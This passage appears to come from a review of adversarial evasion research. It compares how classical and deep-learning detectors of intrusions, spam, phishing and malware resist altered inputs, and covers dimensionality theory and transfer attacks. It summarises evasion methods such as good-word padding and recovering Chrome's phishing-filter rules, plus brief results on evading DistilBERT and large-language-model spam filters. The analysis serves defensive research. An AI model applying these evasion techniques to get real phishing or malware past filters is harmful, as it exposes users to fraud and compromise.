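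Hossain and Moriano created the altered messages with gradients from a neural network and also tested them on four tree-based models. One of these, extra trees, resembles a random forest but picks its thresholds more randomly. The table shows results for the strongest of the three attacks, at a budget of 5, on forged messages that switch on the reversing lights.

| Detector | Missed before the attack, % | Missed after the attack, % |
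|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8 | 95.0 |
| Random forest | 1.7 | 92.7 |
| XGBoost | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Extra trees | 1.8 | 50.3 |
| Neural network | 11.0 | 45.5 |

Hossain and Moriano call the percentage of messages missed after the attack an attack success rate, but it includes messages that the detector already missed before the attack. Of the messages that each detector had caught beforehand, the attack got at least 39% past the neural network, 49% past extra trees and 92% past the random forest. The network kept more of its detections than three of the four tree-based models, even though the attack used a neural network's gradients.

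Their conclusion is nearly the reverse. They recommend extra trees and stress that the neural network failed completely in one scenario, which used forged engine-temperature readings. But the network had already missed all 88 of those messages before the attack, and the test of altered messages included only six. The failure therefore reflects poor detection of that kind of forgery rather than successful evasion.

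Two of the three attacks, one taking a single gradient step and the other several, did not change the tree-based models' misses on the reversing-light messages at either budget. The third attack, which caused all the damage, also takes several steps but starts from a random point. So most of the damage may have come from the random start, perhaps because the network's gradient was zero for many messages. Unlike Zaro, Hossain and Moriano did not include a control with purely random changes, which would have settled the question.

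If random changes are enough to evade detection, the trees had probably learned the exact byte values of the forged messages and set thresholds close to them. Changing a few bytes would then mean a forged message no longer matched what the trees had learned. The same changes might also stop the message from switching on the lights, and Hossain and Moriano do not claim that the altered messages still work.

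The results for other forgeries are mixed. Extra trees caught every altered message in a flood of random data, while XGBoost missed about half and the neural network missed 4%. After the attack, every detector missed more than 85% of the messages that switch the reversing lights off, but the neural network had missed 63% of them even before the attack.

### Differences within each kind

A network's depth can matter as much as the choice between a network and a tree ensemble. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five networks with one to five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. All five caught at least 99.9% of unaltered attack flows. A white-box attacker then moved every feature by 0.1 standard deviations in a single gradient step.

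| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection after the attack, % | 70.0 | 53.3 | 28.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |

The extra layers made the networks easier to evade and no more accurate on unaltered flows, which counts against the claim that depth itself protects a detector. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the result to the greater complexity of the deeper networks. But most of the added layers were also wider than the first one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. It also used only one simple attack, which could change every feature, and included no tree-based classifiers.

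Classical detectors vary just as widely. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks against each other, one to generate altered attack traffic and the other to recognize it. They tested the resulting traffic on seven ordinary detectors, using NSL-KDD, an older collection of network records.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | Drop |
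|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 77.1 | 76.3 | 0.8 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 80.1 | 73.2 | 6.8 |
| Neural network | 78.9 | 71.5 | 7.4 |
| Bagging (a tree ensemble) | 78.9 | 67.4 | 11.5 |
| Decision tree | 78.0 | 64.1 | 13.9 |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 76.7 | 59.0 | 17.7 |
| Linear discriminant (linear) | 77.8 | 57.3 | 20.6 |

The neural network lost less performance than the linear models and about as much as the boosted trees. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, which compares a flow with the most similar ones in the training data, lost almost none. This ranking may partly reflect how Soltani and colleagues trained the generator. They trained it against a group that included nearest neighbour, logistic regression and the linear discriminant, and it may have learned to fool the two linear models, which could outvote nearest neighbour.

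The figures for a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, are less reliable. The decision tree's F1 falls by 11.6 points in the text but rises by 5.5 in the accompanying table. None of the seven detectors loses more than four points in that table, so the large differences on NSL-KDD may not hold for other traffic.

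## Phishing pages and spam: simple and deep filters under attack

Spammers and phishers have more freedom than network attackers because they write the whole message or web page that the filter reads. In network traffic, part of what a detector measures depends on the victim's replies, which the attacker can't easily change. The main constraint on spammers and phishers is that their work must still convince a human reader. A spam message must still make its offer, and a phishing page, which imitates a trusted site to collect passwords, must still look like that site.

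### Good words in a spam filter

The good-word attack adds harmless words to a spam message until they outweigh the suspicious ones. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words this takes against two linear filters. The first, naive Bayes, was then the most popular kind of spam filter. It weights each word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The second, a maximum-entropy filter, is a form of logistic regression that adjusts all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail.

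A naive Bayes weight is the logarithm of a ratio, the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. With invented frequencies and logarithms to base 2, five words might have these weights:

| Word | Where it is more common | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| prize | spam, 8 times | +3 |
| claim | spam, 4 times | +2 |
| meeting | legitimate mail, 4 times | −2 |
| attached | legitimate mail, 4 times | −2 |
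| agenda | legitimate mail, 8 times | −3 |

Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above zero. A message containing "claim" and "prize" scores 5. Adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers the score to 1, so the message is still blocked. Adding "agenda" as well lowers it to −2, and the message gets through. The suspicious words are still there, but the added words outweigh them, just as added features outweighed the evidence in the Android detectors.

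Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, with nearly 290,000 features, and set both to a false-positive rate of 10%. That rate is high, partly because users had mislabelled some messages. The table shows how many words the attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, how many test messages the attacker had to send first.

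| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with public spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing words on a borderline message | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with such words. So an attacker needed some information about the filter or ordinary mail, but public word lists were enough.

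Of the two linear filters, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before the attack, but it was easier to evade once the attacker could test words on it. Nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. It had given some words very large negative weights, which helped it on ordinary mail but also helped the attacker.

Retraining on attacked messages restored both filters to about their original performance, but the attacker in that test kept using the old word list. Lowd and Meek say they are assuming, and hoping, that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

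### Chrome's phishing filter

About a decade later, a similar attack worked on a filter with more than a billion users. In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, took apart the phishing-page filter in Google's Chrome browser and found a logistic regression with 2,130 rules. Apart from one constant, each rule multiplies a weight by the values of one to four features, such as a term on the page or a property of its address. The filter adds up the results to get a total *L*, which it converts into a score between 0 and 1:

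score = e^*L* / (1 + e^*L*)

A page counts as phishing if its score is at least 0.5, which means that *L* is at least zero.

The filter runs on the user's computer, so an attacker can inspect it. Google had stored the features only as hashes, which conceal the original text, but Liang and colleagues fully recovered 84.8% of the rules by hashing likely candidates and looking for matches. They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, and all 100 evaded the filter. Evasion took an average of 3.7 added terms or 2.2 added elements of page structure. Adding six terms to an imitation Chase Bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, which corresponds to a fall in *L* from about 6.6 to −1.0. An attacker can add text that visitors don't see, so such changes need not spoil a page's appearance, although Google's developers had expected them to.

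After defeating a classical filter, Liang and colleagues proposed deep learning as a remedy, expecting it to produce "naturally robust" filters. They reasoned that even an attacker with the complete network could not work out how its internal features relate to the raw page. This is close to the vendors' argument about learned features.

Google later added a convolutional network to Chrome, and the same research group tested it. The network reads a screenshot shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels and gives it one benign score and 18 phishing scores, which probably correspond to commonly imitated sites. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues collected 135 phishing pages that the network caught and evaded the network with an altered version of each.

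The attack followed the network's gradients, so the researchers didn't need to understand its internal features. Since every Chrome user also has the model file, the 2016 argument fails here.

The network did make the attack take more work. Altering a page took an average of 10.7 minutes of computing, and the changes affected what the victim sees, though most victims would probably not notice. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly pointed out changes on 34% of the altered pages, but they also reported changes on 33% of the unaltered ones.

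Chrome still included the older logistic regression, and the 2016 method still evaded it. Only 20 of the 135 pages needed that extra step. Miao and colleagues had selected pages that the network caught, so this count doesn't show that the network is the better detector.

### Three detectors on the same web pages

The two Chrome filters read different inputs, so comparing their results can't show whether a difference comes from the model or its features. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) gave the same features to logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional network. The full set has 57 features, 35 from the page's address and 22 from its HTML, the code that describes its content and layout. They used two datasets, Zenodo and δPhish, and repeated every experiment 50 times with different random samples.

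Their attacks differ in where the attacker intervenes:

- On the website, the attacker edits the page or its address. Any phisher can do this.
- During preprocessing, the attacker changes the extracted features, but the values must still pass the detector's consistency checks.
- Just before the model, the attacker changes the features after those checks, so the values need not match any possible page.

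The second and third positions require write access to the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker could get this access by, for instance, compromising the device that runs it. They concentrate on the website attack that takes the least effort, in which the phisher knows some of the features, guesses what to change and never sees the detector's output. The table shows this attack's effect on detectors that use all 57 features when the phisher changes both the address and the HTML.

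| Detector | Detection on δPhish before | Detection on δPhish after | Effect on Zenodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86% | 36% | large fall |
| Random forest | about 95% | about 80% | no significant change (*p* = 0.22) |
| Convolutional network | about 95% | about 80% | small but significant fall (*p* = 0.002) |

Logistic regression lost more than half of its detections on δPhish, while the random forest and the neural network each lost about a sixth. The big difference was between the linear model and the two non-linear ones. Anyone who compared only logistic regression with the neural network would have credited deep learning with an advantage that the random forest shares.

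The Zenodo result is weak evidence that classical methods can be more resilient than deep ones, although Apruzzese and colleagues read it that way. Showing that the two detectors differ would require comparing them directly, not just finding a significant fall for one and a non-significant fall for the other. The 50 samples also came from the same dataset, and their overlap makes the *p*-values look more certain than they are. On δPhish, the network held up slightly better than the forest, although it was the weaker detector before the attack.

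The ranking on Zenodo also changes with where the attacker makes the changes. When the attacker altered the features inside the detector, the network caught clearly more phishing pages than the forest. Changes made just before the model severely reduced detection for most detectors that used all 57 features. But the forest and the network on Zenodo withstood changes to the HTML features, which had little influence on their decisions.

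The choice of features protected detectors more dependably. Changing only the HTML did not affect a detector that used only the address, and changing only the address did not affect one that used only the HTML. But restricting the features can lower detection. On δPhish, a random forest that used only the address caught just 56% of phishing pages before any attack. Its detection rose to about 84% when the attacker changed the address, because the guessed changes made the pages look more suspicious.

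So the study measures resistance to a phisher who guesses how to evade the detector without studying it. Apruzzese and colleagues defend this choice on economic grounds, arguing that phishing is cheap, blocklists soon catch most pages, and few phishers would spend days studying a detector. This is plausible for a single page but less convincing for a filter like Chrome's, where one attacker can study the model once and use the results on many pages against all the filter's users.

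### The 2021 contest

An attacker who can see a detector's scores may not need days to evade it. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a phishing track added that year to an evasion contest that had previously covered only Windows malware. Entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and could query seven models for their scores. To earn the maximum of 70 points, they had to bring every page's score below 0.1 on every model without changing how the page looked in a browser.

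Four of the nine participants scored all 70. The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries, fewer than five for each successful evasion. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about the models.

The seven models were versions of one detector that read a page's HTML, so the contest can't show whether a classical or a deep model is harder to evade. In each successive version, the organisers limited the range of more features so that attackers could not win by pushing them to extremes. This helped a little, since adding a large block of hidden Wikipedia text (a good-word attack on a web page) worked on only three of the seven. The winners had to encode the phishing page so that the browser would restore it, and mix the encoded data with long passages of ordinary prose.

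The harder versions also gave high scores to harmless pages. When Kaspersky's team submitted clean pages such as Wikipedia's, four of the seven models returned scores well above 0.1. The attackers evaded even these models, which would have raised false alarms on ordinary websites at the contest's threshold. Kaspersky concludes that a real product should not rely on HTML alone.

### Classical filters and language models

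Filters based on language models might resist the good-word attack better because they process words in context instead of adding up separate weights. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) tested this on email in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*. They compared logistic regression on up to 20,000 words and word pairs with DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Both learned from the same collection of 82,255 emails, but hardware limits restricted DistilBERT's training to 50,000 of them.

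Both filters then classified 275 emails that an earlier study had altered with four automatic tools. These tools replace words or change letters while trying to preserve the meaning.

| Result, % | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary emails | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Accuracy, altered set | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| Phishing caught, ordinary emails | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Phishing caught, altered set | 87.1 | 90.8 |
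| Legitimate mail flagged, ordinary emails | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Legitimate mail flagged, altered set | 69.6 | 75.9 |

Ahmed and Pourmoafi conclude that logistic regression and DistilBERT are about equally vulnerable, since their accuracy on the altered set differs by one email. But most of the errors were false alarms on legitimate mail, which don't help a phisher get past the filter. False alarms made up 78 of logistic regression's 99 errors and 85 of DistilBERT's 100.

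DistilBERT missed slightly fewer phishing emails, 15 of 163 against 21. It also flagged more legitimate mail, so this advantage might disappear at an equal false-positive rate. The two sets of emails come from different sources, so some of the decline may reflect unfamiliar mail rather than the attack. An attack success rate cannot be calculated because the table has no results for the 275 emails before they were altered.

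The gap was similarly small on 5,000 new phishing emails generated by a program, of which DistilBERT caught 89.0% and logistic regression 85.0%. Nobody had rewritten these emails to get past either filter, so the test measured only how well the filters recognise new phishing. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an earlier study in which phishing emails from ChatGPT, Claude and Bard evaded detection in more than 70% of cases. The figure suggests that fluent machine-written phishing is a serious problem, but it doesn't separate classical from deep filters.

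The same review mentions altered spam that got past machine-learning classifiers over 90% of the time, and altered spam that cut the accuracy of deep-learning filters by over 15%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a success rate and the second is a fall in accuracy. If the test set is mainly legitimate mail, a filter's accuracy may fall only modestly even when most attacks succeed, so the figures don't establish a large advantage for deep learning.

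The strongest claim for newer filters comes from *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), which tested large language models on spam text messages and reports that they lost little accuracy under attack. GPT-4 was resilient even without training on spam examples. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which support vector machines, random forests, neural networks and filters built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, were all easy to attack. If the contrast is right, large language models are harder to evade than both classical classifiers and other deep networks. However, the older filters were tested in a different study, so this is not a controlled comparison.

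The filters people use are less reassuring. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested messaging apps, online spam-checking services and openly available models, using only alterations that survive delivery to a real phone. Every system missed more than 5% of unaltered spam and was vulnerable to altered messages. Salman and colleagues also trained their own filters on altered messages. These filters resisted similar alterations well but did much worse against different kinds, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

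The email comparison included no such switch. The 275 emails existed before Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained DistilBERT and logistic regression, so the attacker could not respond to either filter's particular weaknesses. DistilBERT's small advantage was therefore shown only against a non-adaptive attacker. The closest adaptive test of a deep phishing detector is the attack on Chrome's image network, where the deep detector's advantage disappeared on all 135 pages. However, that network processes screenshots, and nobody in these studies tailored equally strong attacks to a classical text filter and a large language model on the same messages.

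## Whether a higher-dimensional representation resists perturbation

Some of the vendors' case rests on dimension, the idea that a detector with very many inputs should hardly notice a small change to a few of them. But "dimension" can mean at least three things here:

- The number of input features, written *d* below.
- The width of a hidden representation, which is the number of units in one of a network's hidden layers.
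- The intrinsic dimension of the data. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, defines this as the number of features in a minimal representation of the data. If ten strings always occur together in apps, they add ten to *d* but at most one to the intrinsic dimension.

A deep-learning detector doesn't necessarily have more dimensions than a classical one. In the Android benchmark, the classical detector Drebin and the deep-learning detector DeepDrebin take the same 10,000 strings as input, and Lowd and Meek's linear spam filters had nearly 290,000 features. Hidden layers often represent the input in fewer dimensions, as they do in DeepDrebin and MalConv.

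### A linear detector with more features

A linear detector is simple enough to work out exactly what more features do. Suppose it has *d* features and every weight has the size 1/√*d*. The squares of the weights then add up to 1, so the list of weights has a Euclidean length of 1 (the square root of the sum of squares) for any *d*. A malicious sample scores 1 above the threshold, and this distance is its margin. The change needed for evasion depends on what the attacker may alter:

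- If every feature may move by ε, each one lowers the score by ε/√*d*, and all of them together lower it by ε√*d*. Evasion needs ε = 1/√*d*.
- If only the total Euclidean length of the change is limited, the best attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The score then falls by exactly the length of the change, so evasion needs a length of 1.
- If *k* features may each move by 1, the score falls by *k*/√*d*, so evasion needs *k* = √*d*.

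The first two rows of the table give the results for 100 and 10,000 features. The other two change one assumption each.

| Detector | Move needed in every feature | Total length needed | Features to change by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features, margin 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 features, margin 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 features, margin 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 features, margin 1, equal weights on 4 features and none on the rest | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

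So going from 100 to 10,000 features makes evasion ten times easier for an attacker who can change every feature slightly. It makes no difference to an attacker limited by the total length of the perturbation, and it makes evasion ten times harder for one who can change only a few features. This last attacker has to change more features, but a smaller share of them, 1% instead of 10%.

In the third row, the margin grows with √*d*, as one would expect if the new features carried as much evidence of malice as the old ones. In that case, extra dimensions don't weaken the defence and often strengthen it. But the margin also grows if the detector merely records each fact as a hundred duplicate features. The number of features the attacker must change then rises from 10 to 1,000, although ten edits to the actual file still change all of them.

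The detector in the fourth row takes 10,000 features as input but depends on only four, and changing two of those is enough to evade it. Drebin seems closer to this detector than to the evenly weighted ones, since DroidBreaker evaded Drebin by changing about one feature per app.

More features do help if the attacker can't change them. Suppose the attacker can change only 100 of the 10,000 features in the second row. Changing each by ε shifts the score by 100 × ε/100 = ε, so each must move by 1 instead of 0.01. Zaro suspected that this kind of protection was behind the tree ensembles' results on network traffic.

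### Spreading the weights

Sec-SVM, the more evenly weighted variant of Drebin, came from this sort of reasoning. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) defines a detector's sensitivity as the fall in its score divided by the size of the change that caused it. If an attacker changes *K* yes-or-no features, the score can fall by at most the sum of the *K* largest absolute weights. The sensitivity is therefore at most the average of those *K* values, which is at most the largest of them.

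A cap on the largest weight sets a minimum number of changes an attacker must make. With a cap of 0.5, removing a margin of 5 takes at least ten changes. Sec-SVM trains like Drebin's ordinary support vector machine, except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit. To classify well within those limits, it has to spread weight over many features.

Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity. A model that relies on few features is simpler to describe, but an attacker needs to change fewer features to evade it. Sec-SVM is designed to keep many features, including some redundant ones.

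In their test, both detectors used 10,000 features and had a false-positive rate of 1%. Against an attacker who knew the weights, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Since *d* was the same for both, the gain came from how the weights were spread, not from a higher dimension. Both detectors are linear, so one of the better arguments for using many features comes from classical machine learning.

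The protection fails once the attacker can make enough changes, and white-box attackers in the Android benchmark evaded Sec-SVM every time. Demontis and colleagues had anticipated this limit, pointing out that after many changes a malicious app's features look almost exactly like a benign app's, and no learning method can then separate the two.

They also draw on earlier work by Xu and colleagues that matches each way of restraining the weights to a type of attacker. An ordinary support vector machine keeps the Euclidean length of its weight vector small, which suits defence against an attacker who changes every feature slightly, with a limit on the total length of the change. Restraining the largest weight suits defence against an attacker who changes a few features completely.

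### Input dimension and hidden width in neural networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up, as they do for the first attacker above. They expected the damage to grow in proportion to *d*. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this to √*d*, because the typical weight in a layer shrinks as the number of inputs grows, as in the example.

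The proof of the √*d* rule applies to networks that have not yet been trained. It assumes that the starting weights are random and uncorrelated, with an average of zero and a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, and that about half the hidden units output zero. Under these conditions, the starting weights exactly offset the number of paths through the network, so the result is the same for shallow and deep networks and for most ways of connecting the layers.

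If the attacker's budget is fixed, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula gives the same pattern as the linear example. The damage grows as √*d* when every input may move by a set amount, stays constant for a set Euclidean length, and shrinks as 1/√*d* when the sum of all the moves is limited. They describe their networks as more vulnerable at higher dimension however one measures the change, which seems to contradict the table, because they let the budget grow with *d* to keep the typical change per pixel constant.

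Training breaks the assumption of random weights, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged small photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Vulnerability still grew with √*d* after ordinary training. Strong adversarial training weakened the growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. With photographs that were originally large, adversarially trained networks did better on the full-size versions than on shrunken ones, evidently because the extra pixels, unlike copied ones, carried useful information.

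There is less evidence on hidden width. A wider layer doesn't by itself give an attacker more work, because the attacker changes only the input and the network computes the hidden values from it. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) reports that dimensionality in the early layers of two image networks predicts their vulnerability to worst-case changes. This is only a correlation in image networks, but it hardly suggests that a high-dimensional representation protects a network. The traffic detectors that elShehaby and Matrawy made deeper, and mostly wider, also became easier to evade.

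### Intrinsic dimension

In 2017, Amsaleg and colleagues argued that vulnerability to perturbation rises with the intrinsic dimension of the data. The effect is easiest to see in nearest-neighbour methods. If the data around a sample have a local intrinsic dimension of ℓ, the number of neighbours within a distance *r* grows roughly as *r*^ℓ. The hundredth-nearest neighbour is therefore about 100^(1/ℓ) times as far away as the nearest, which is 10 times for ℓ = 2 but only 1.26 times for ℓ = 20. When many neighbours are almost equally close, a small perturbation of the sample can change which one is nearest.

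*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for similarity search systems. As the local intrinsic dimension rises, the relative change an attacker needs gets smaller and varies less around its average. If a richer representation spreads the data over more independent directions, this theory predicts that it will be easier to attack.

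### Are evasive samples inevitable?

A third line of theory concerns the feature space itself and applies to any classifier, classical or deep. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat each sample as a point in a cube with one dimension per feature, each running from 0 to 1. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. So if a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, nearly every point in the cube lies close to points it assigns to other classes.

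How many real samples this catches depends on how the class is spread through the cube. Let *U* be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, where 1 means that it is spread perfectly evenly. A random sample of the class is either misclassified already or can be moved to another label by a change of Euclidean length ε, with a probability of at least

1 − *U*e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected the formula to this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, it gives 99.3% for any *d*. The cube's diagonal has length 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000, so a change of length 1 falls from 10% of the diagonal to 1%.

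Shafahi and colleagues give a second formula for an attacker who may change at most *k* features by any amount. The probability is at least 1 − 2*U*e^(−*k*²/*d*). With *U* = 1, this bound reaches 99% at about 23 features for *d* = 100 and about 230 for *d* = 10,000, the same √*d* growth as in the linear example. Their theorem about the inevitability of evasion is therefore compatible with an attacker needing more changes in higher dimensions.

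The guarantee depends on *U*, though. If the class is packed tightly enough that *U* is 1,000, the first formula gives a negative number at ε = 1 and guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues attribute vulnerability to attack more to the spread of the data than to its dimension. They compared handwritten digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with small colour photographs of almost the same dimension (3,072 numbers each). The photographs, which vary much more, were far easier to attack.

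Other researchers have asked whether real data meet the theorem's conditions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the relevant geometric property from data samples and concluded that this property can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Pal and colleagues later showed that robust classifiers are possible in principle if each class occupies a tiny, well-separated part of the space.

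Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested this on three sets of images, using 192 neural networks. As the images got larger, the classes filled a rapidly shrinking share of the space, so the inevitability formula no longer guaranteed anything. Larger images were still easier to attack. When image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images fell about 6-fold on one set and more than 20-fold on another, even for the most robust network at each size.

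These figures make high dimensions look worse than they are, because the number of inputs rose 39-fold over the same range. The total Euclidean length of the required change therefore grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. In the table's terms, the margin grew, but more slowly than √*d*. Some undefended networks did worse. For a standard network that identified which AI generator had made an image, the total length needed fell by almost half. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of neural networks causes the effect, and they didn't test classical classifiers, which could have helped to answer this.

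### Where security features differ

Most of this theory assumes that features can change by small amounts in any direction. A Drebin string is either in an app or not, so it can't change by 0.01. The last column of the table, where more dimensions can help, applies to such features. Traffic measurements such as durations are closer to the first column, where more dimensions hurt, at least for the features that an attacker controls.

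The density *U* is also of little use for yes-or-no features. All the samples sit on the corners of the cube, which have no volume, so *U* is infinite and the formulas give no guarantee. Versions of the formulas exist for spaces made only of corners, but they require features that vary fairly independently, which app features don't because one library brings in many strings at once.

A detector also has two labels, and only a move from malicious to benign counts as evasion. The inevitability theorem covers a class that takes up at most half the space. If a detector treats most unfamiliar combinations of features as malicious, the theorem applies only to its benign class, so it predicts false alarms rather than evasion. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, though it might annoy its users.

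Attackers also usually can't remove features as freely as they can add them. Monotone detectors exploit this restriction for any number of features *d*, so they are a clear case where a restriction on the attacker matters more than *d*.

Finally, an attacker changes features indirectly, by editing a file. McFadden and colleagues tested detectors with three different feature lists and counted how many code fragments from benign apps would change at least one feature on each. They found 1,739 such fragments for a list of 379 features and 3,143 for a list of 10,000. The longer list has 26 times as many features but less than twice as many useful fragments, so the number of features is a poor guide to how many options an attacker has. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) makes a related distinction for images, varying the number of directions in which the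 attacker may move while keeping the input size fixed.

### Experiments on the number of features

Machine-learning practitioners routinely shorten the feature list because this saves computing time and can improve accuracy on new data. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, warn that it can also make evasion easier. A spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary mail, but a spammer may have to change fewer words to get past it. The last column of the table implies this effect if the weights are fairly even.

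Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to choose features for both accuracy and hardness of evasion. For yes-or-no features, they measure hardness as the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious sample past the detector, averaged over the malicious samples. Their method adds or removes one feature at a time and scores each resulting set by the detector's accuracy plus a multiple of this hardness. They present it as a way to use far fewer features without making the detector easy to evade.

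*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) starts from nearly the opposite idea, that removing features can be a defence. The two positions are less contradictory than they seem, because they use different measures. Zhang and colleagues count changes, while the 2018 paper normalises the size of the change to compare models with different numbers of features. In the linear example, going from 10,000 features to 100 cuts the number of changes from 100 to 10, which makes the model look weaker, but raises the share of features changed from 1% to 10%, which makes it look stronger. The count is surely more relevant for an attacker who has to make each change by hand.

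A more recent experiment on Windows malware supports using fewer features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compares detectors trained on the large EMBER feature set with detectors trained on a smaller, hand-selected set. Every model trained on the selected features resisted at least 93% of attacks. A nearest-neighbour detector resisted 0% with the EMBER features and 93.5% with the selected ones. The researchers preferred a random forest trained on the selected features, which resisted 98.5% of attacks. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, was 94.6%.

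The researchers conclude that EMBER's many features help both the detector, by giving it more information, and the attacker, by including more fragile features. The improvement is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the hand-picked list differs from EMBER in the kind of features as well as their number, and the researchers chose it with robustness in mind. A list of the same length picked at random might have done no better than EMBER. The improvement also appeared in classical detectors.

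The Android benchmark comes closer to varying only the amount of input. Giving Herzog and colleagues' ordinary max-pooled network every string as input barely hindered the white-box attacker. That version also added a text encoder, so even this small change may not be due to the number of features.

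## Transfer attacks: samples made for one model and tried on another

The vendors' argument that learned features are hard to guess applies best to an attacker who can't examine the target detector. Such an attacker can still train a surrogate model on similar data, make samples that evade it and try them on the target. If samples made against a simple linear surrogate also get past a neural network, the attacker doesn't have to guess what the network has learned.

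### Why evasion carries over

Two detectors trained for the same task usually rely on much of the same evidence. For example, a linear model and a neural network trained on the same Android apps will both learn that certain strings are common in benign apps. An attacker who adds the strings that most lower the surrogate's score will therefore tend to lower the target's score too, though usually by less.

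Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much less effective an attack is when it is made on a surrogate model instead of the target. Let *g* be the gradient of the target's score, which lists how fast the score rises with each feature, and *ĝ* the surrogate's gradient. The attacker can change the features by a Euclidean distance of at most ε.

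1. The most damaging small change against the surrogate goes directly against its gradient, so the attacker changes the features by −ε*ĝ*/‖*ĝ*‖, where ‖*ĝ*‖ is the length of *ĝ*.
2. If the target's score is roughly linear over that distance, it falls by ε(*ĝ*·*g*)/‖*ĝ*‖. The product *ĝ*·*g* multiplies the two gradients feature by feature and adds up the results.
3. This equals ε‖*g*‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

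A white-box attacker would follow *g* itself and lower the score by ε‖*g*‖. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of this reduction that the transferred attack achieves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that several detectors use the same two measurements. Each detector gives a malicious sample a score of 4, and any score above zero counts as malicious. The surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With a budget of 1, the attacker lowers the first measurement by 0.6 and the second by 0.8.

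| Detector | Gradient | Alignment with surrogate | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (3, 4) | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Target A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | −4.8 | −0.8 |
| Target B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Target C | (3, −4) | −0.28 | +1.4 | 5.4 |
| Target D | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | −0.96 | 3.04 |

The sample evades target A, which weights the two measurements much as the surrogate does. For target B, a high second measurement is a sign of harmlessness, so the two changes cancel out. The attack makes the sample look more malicious to target C.

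Target D is as well aligned as target A, but its score hardly moves because its gradient is small. Gradient size is therefore the second factor in the account, though it matters only relative to the sample's distance from the threshold. Dividing all of target A's weights and its constant by five would give it target D's gradient, but would also cut the sample's original score from 4 to 0.8, so the attack would still succeed. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between different kinds of model.

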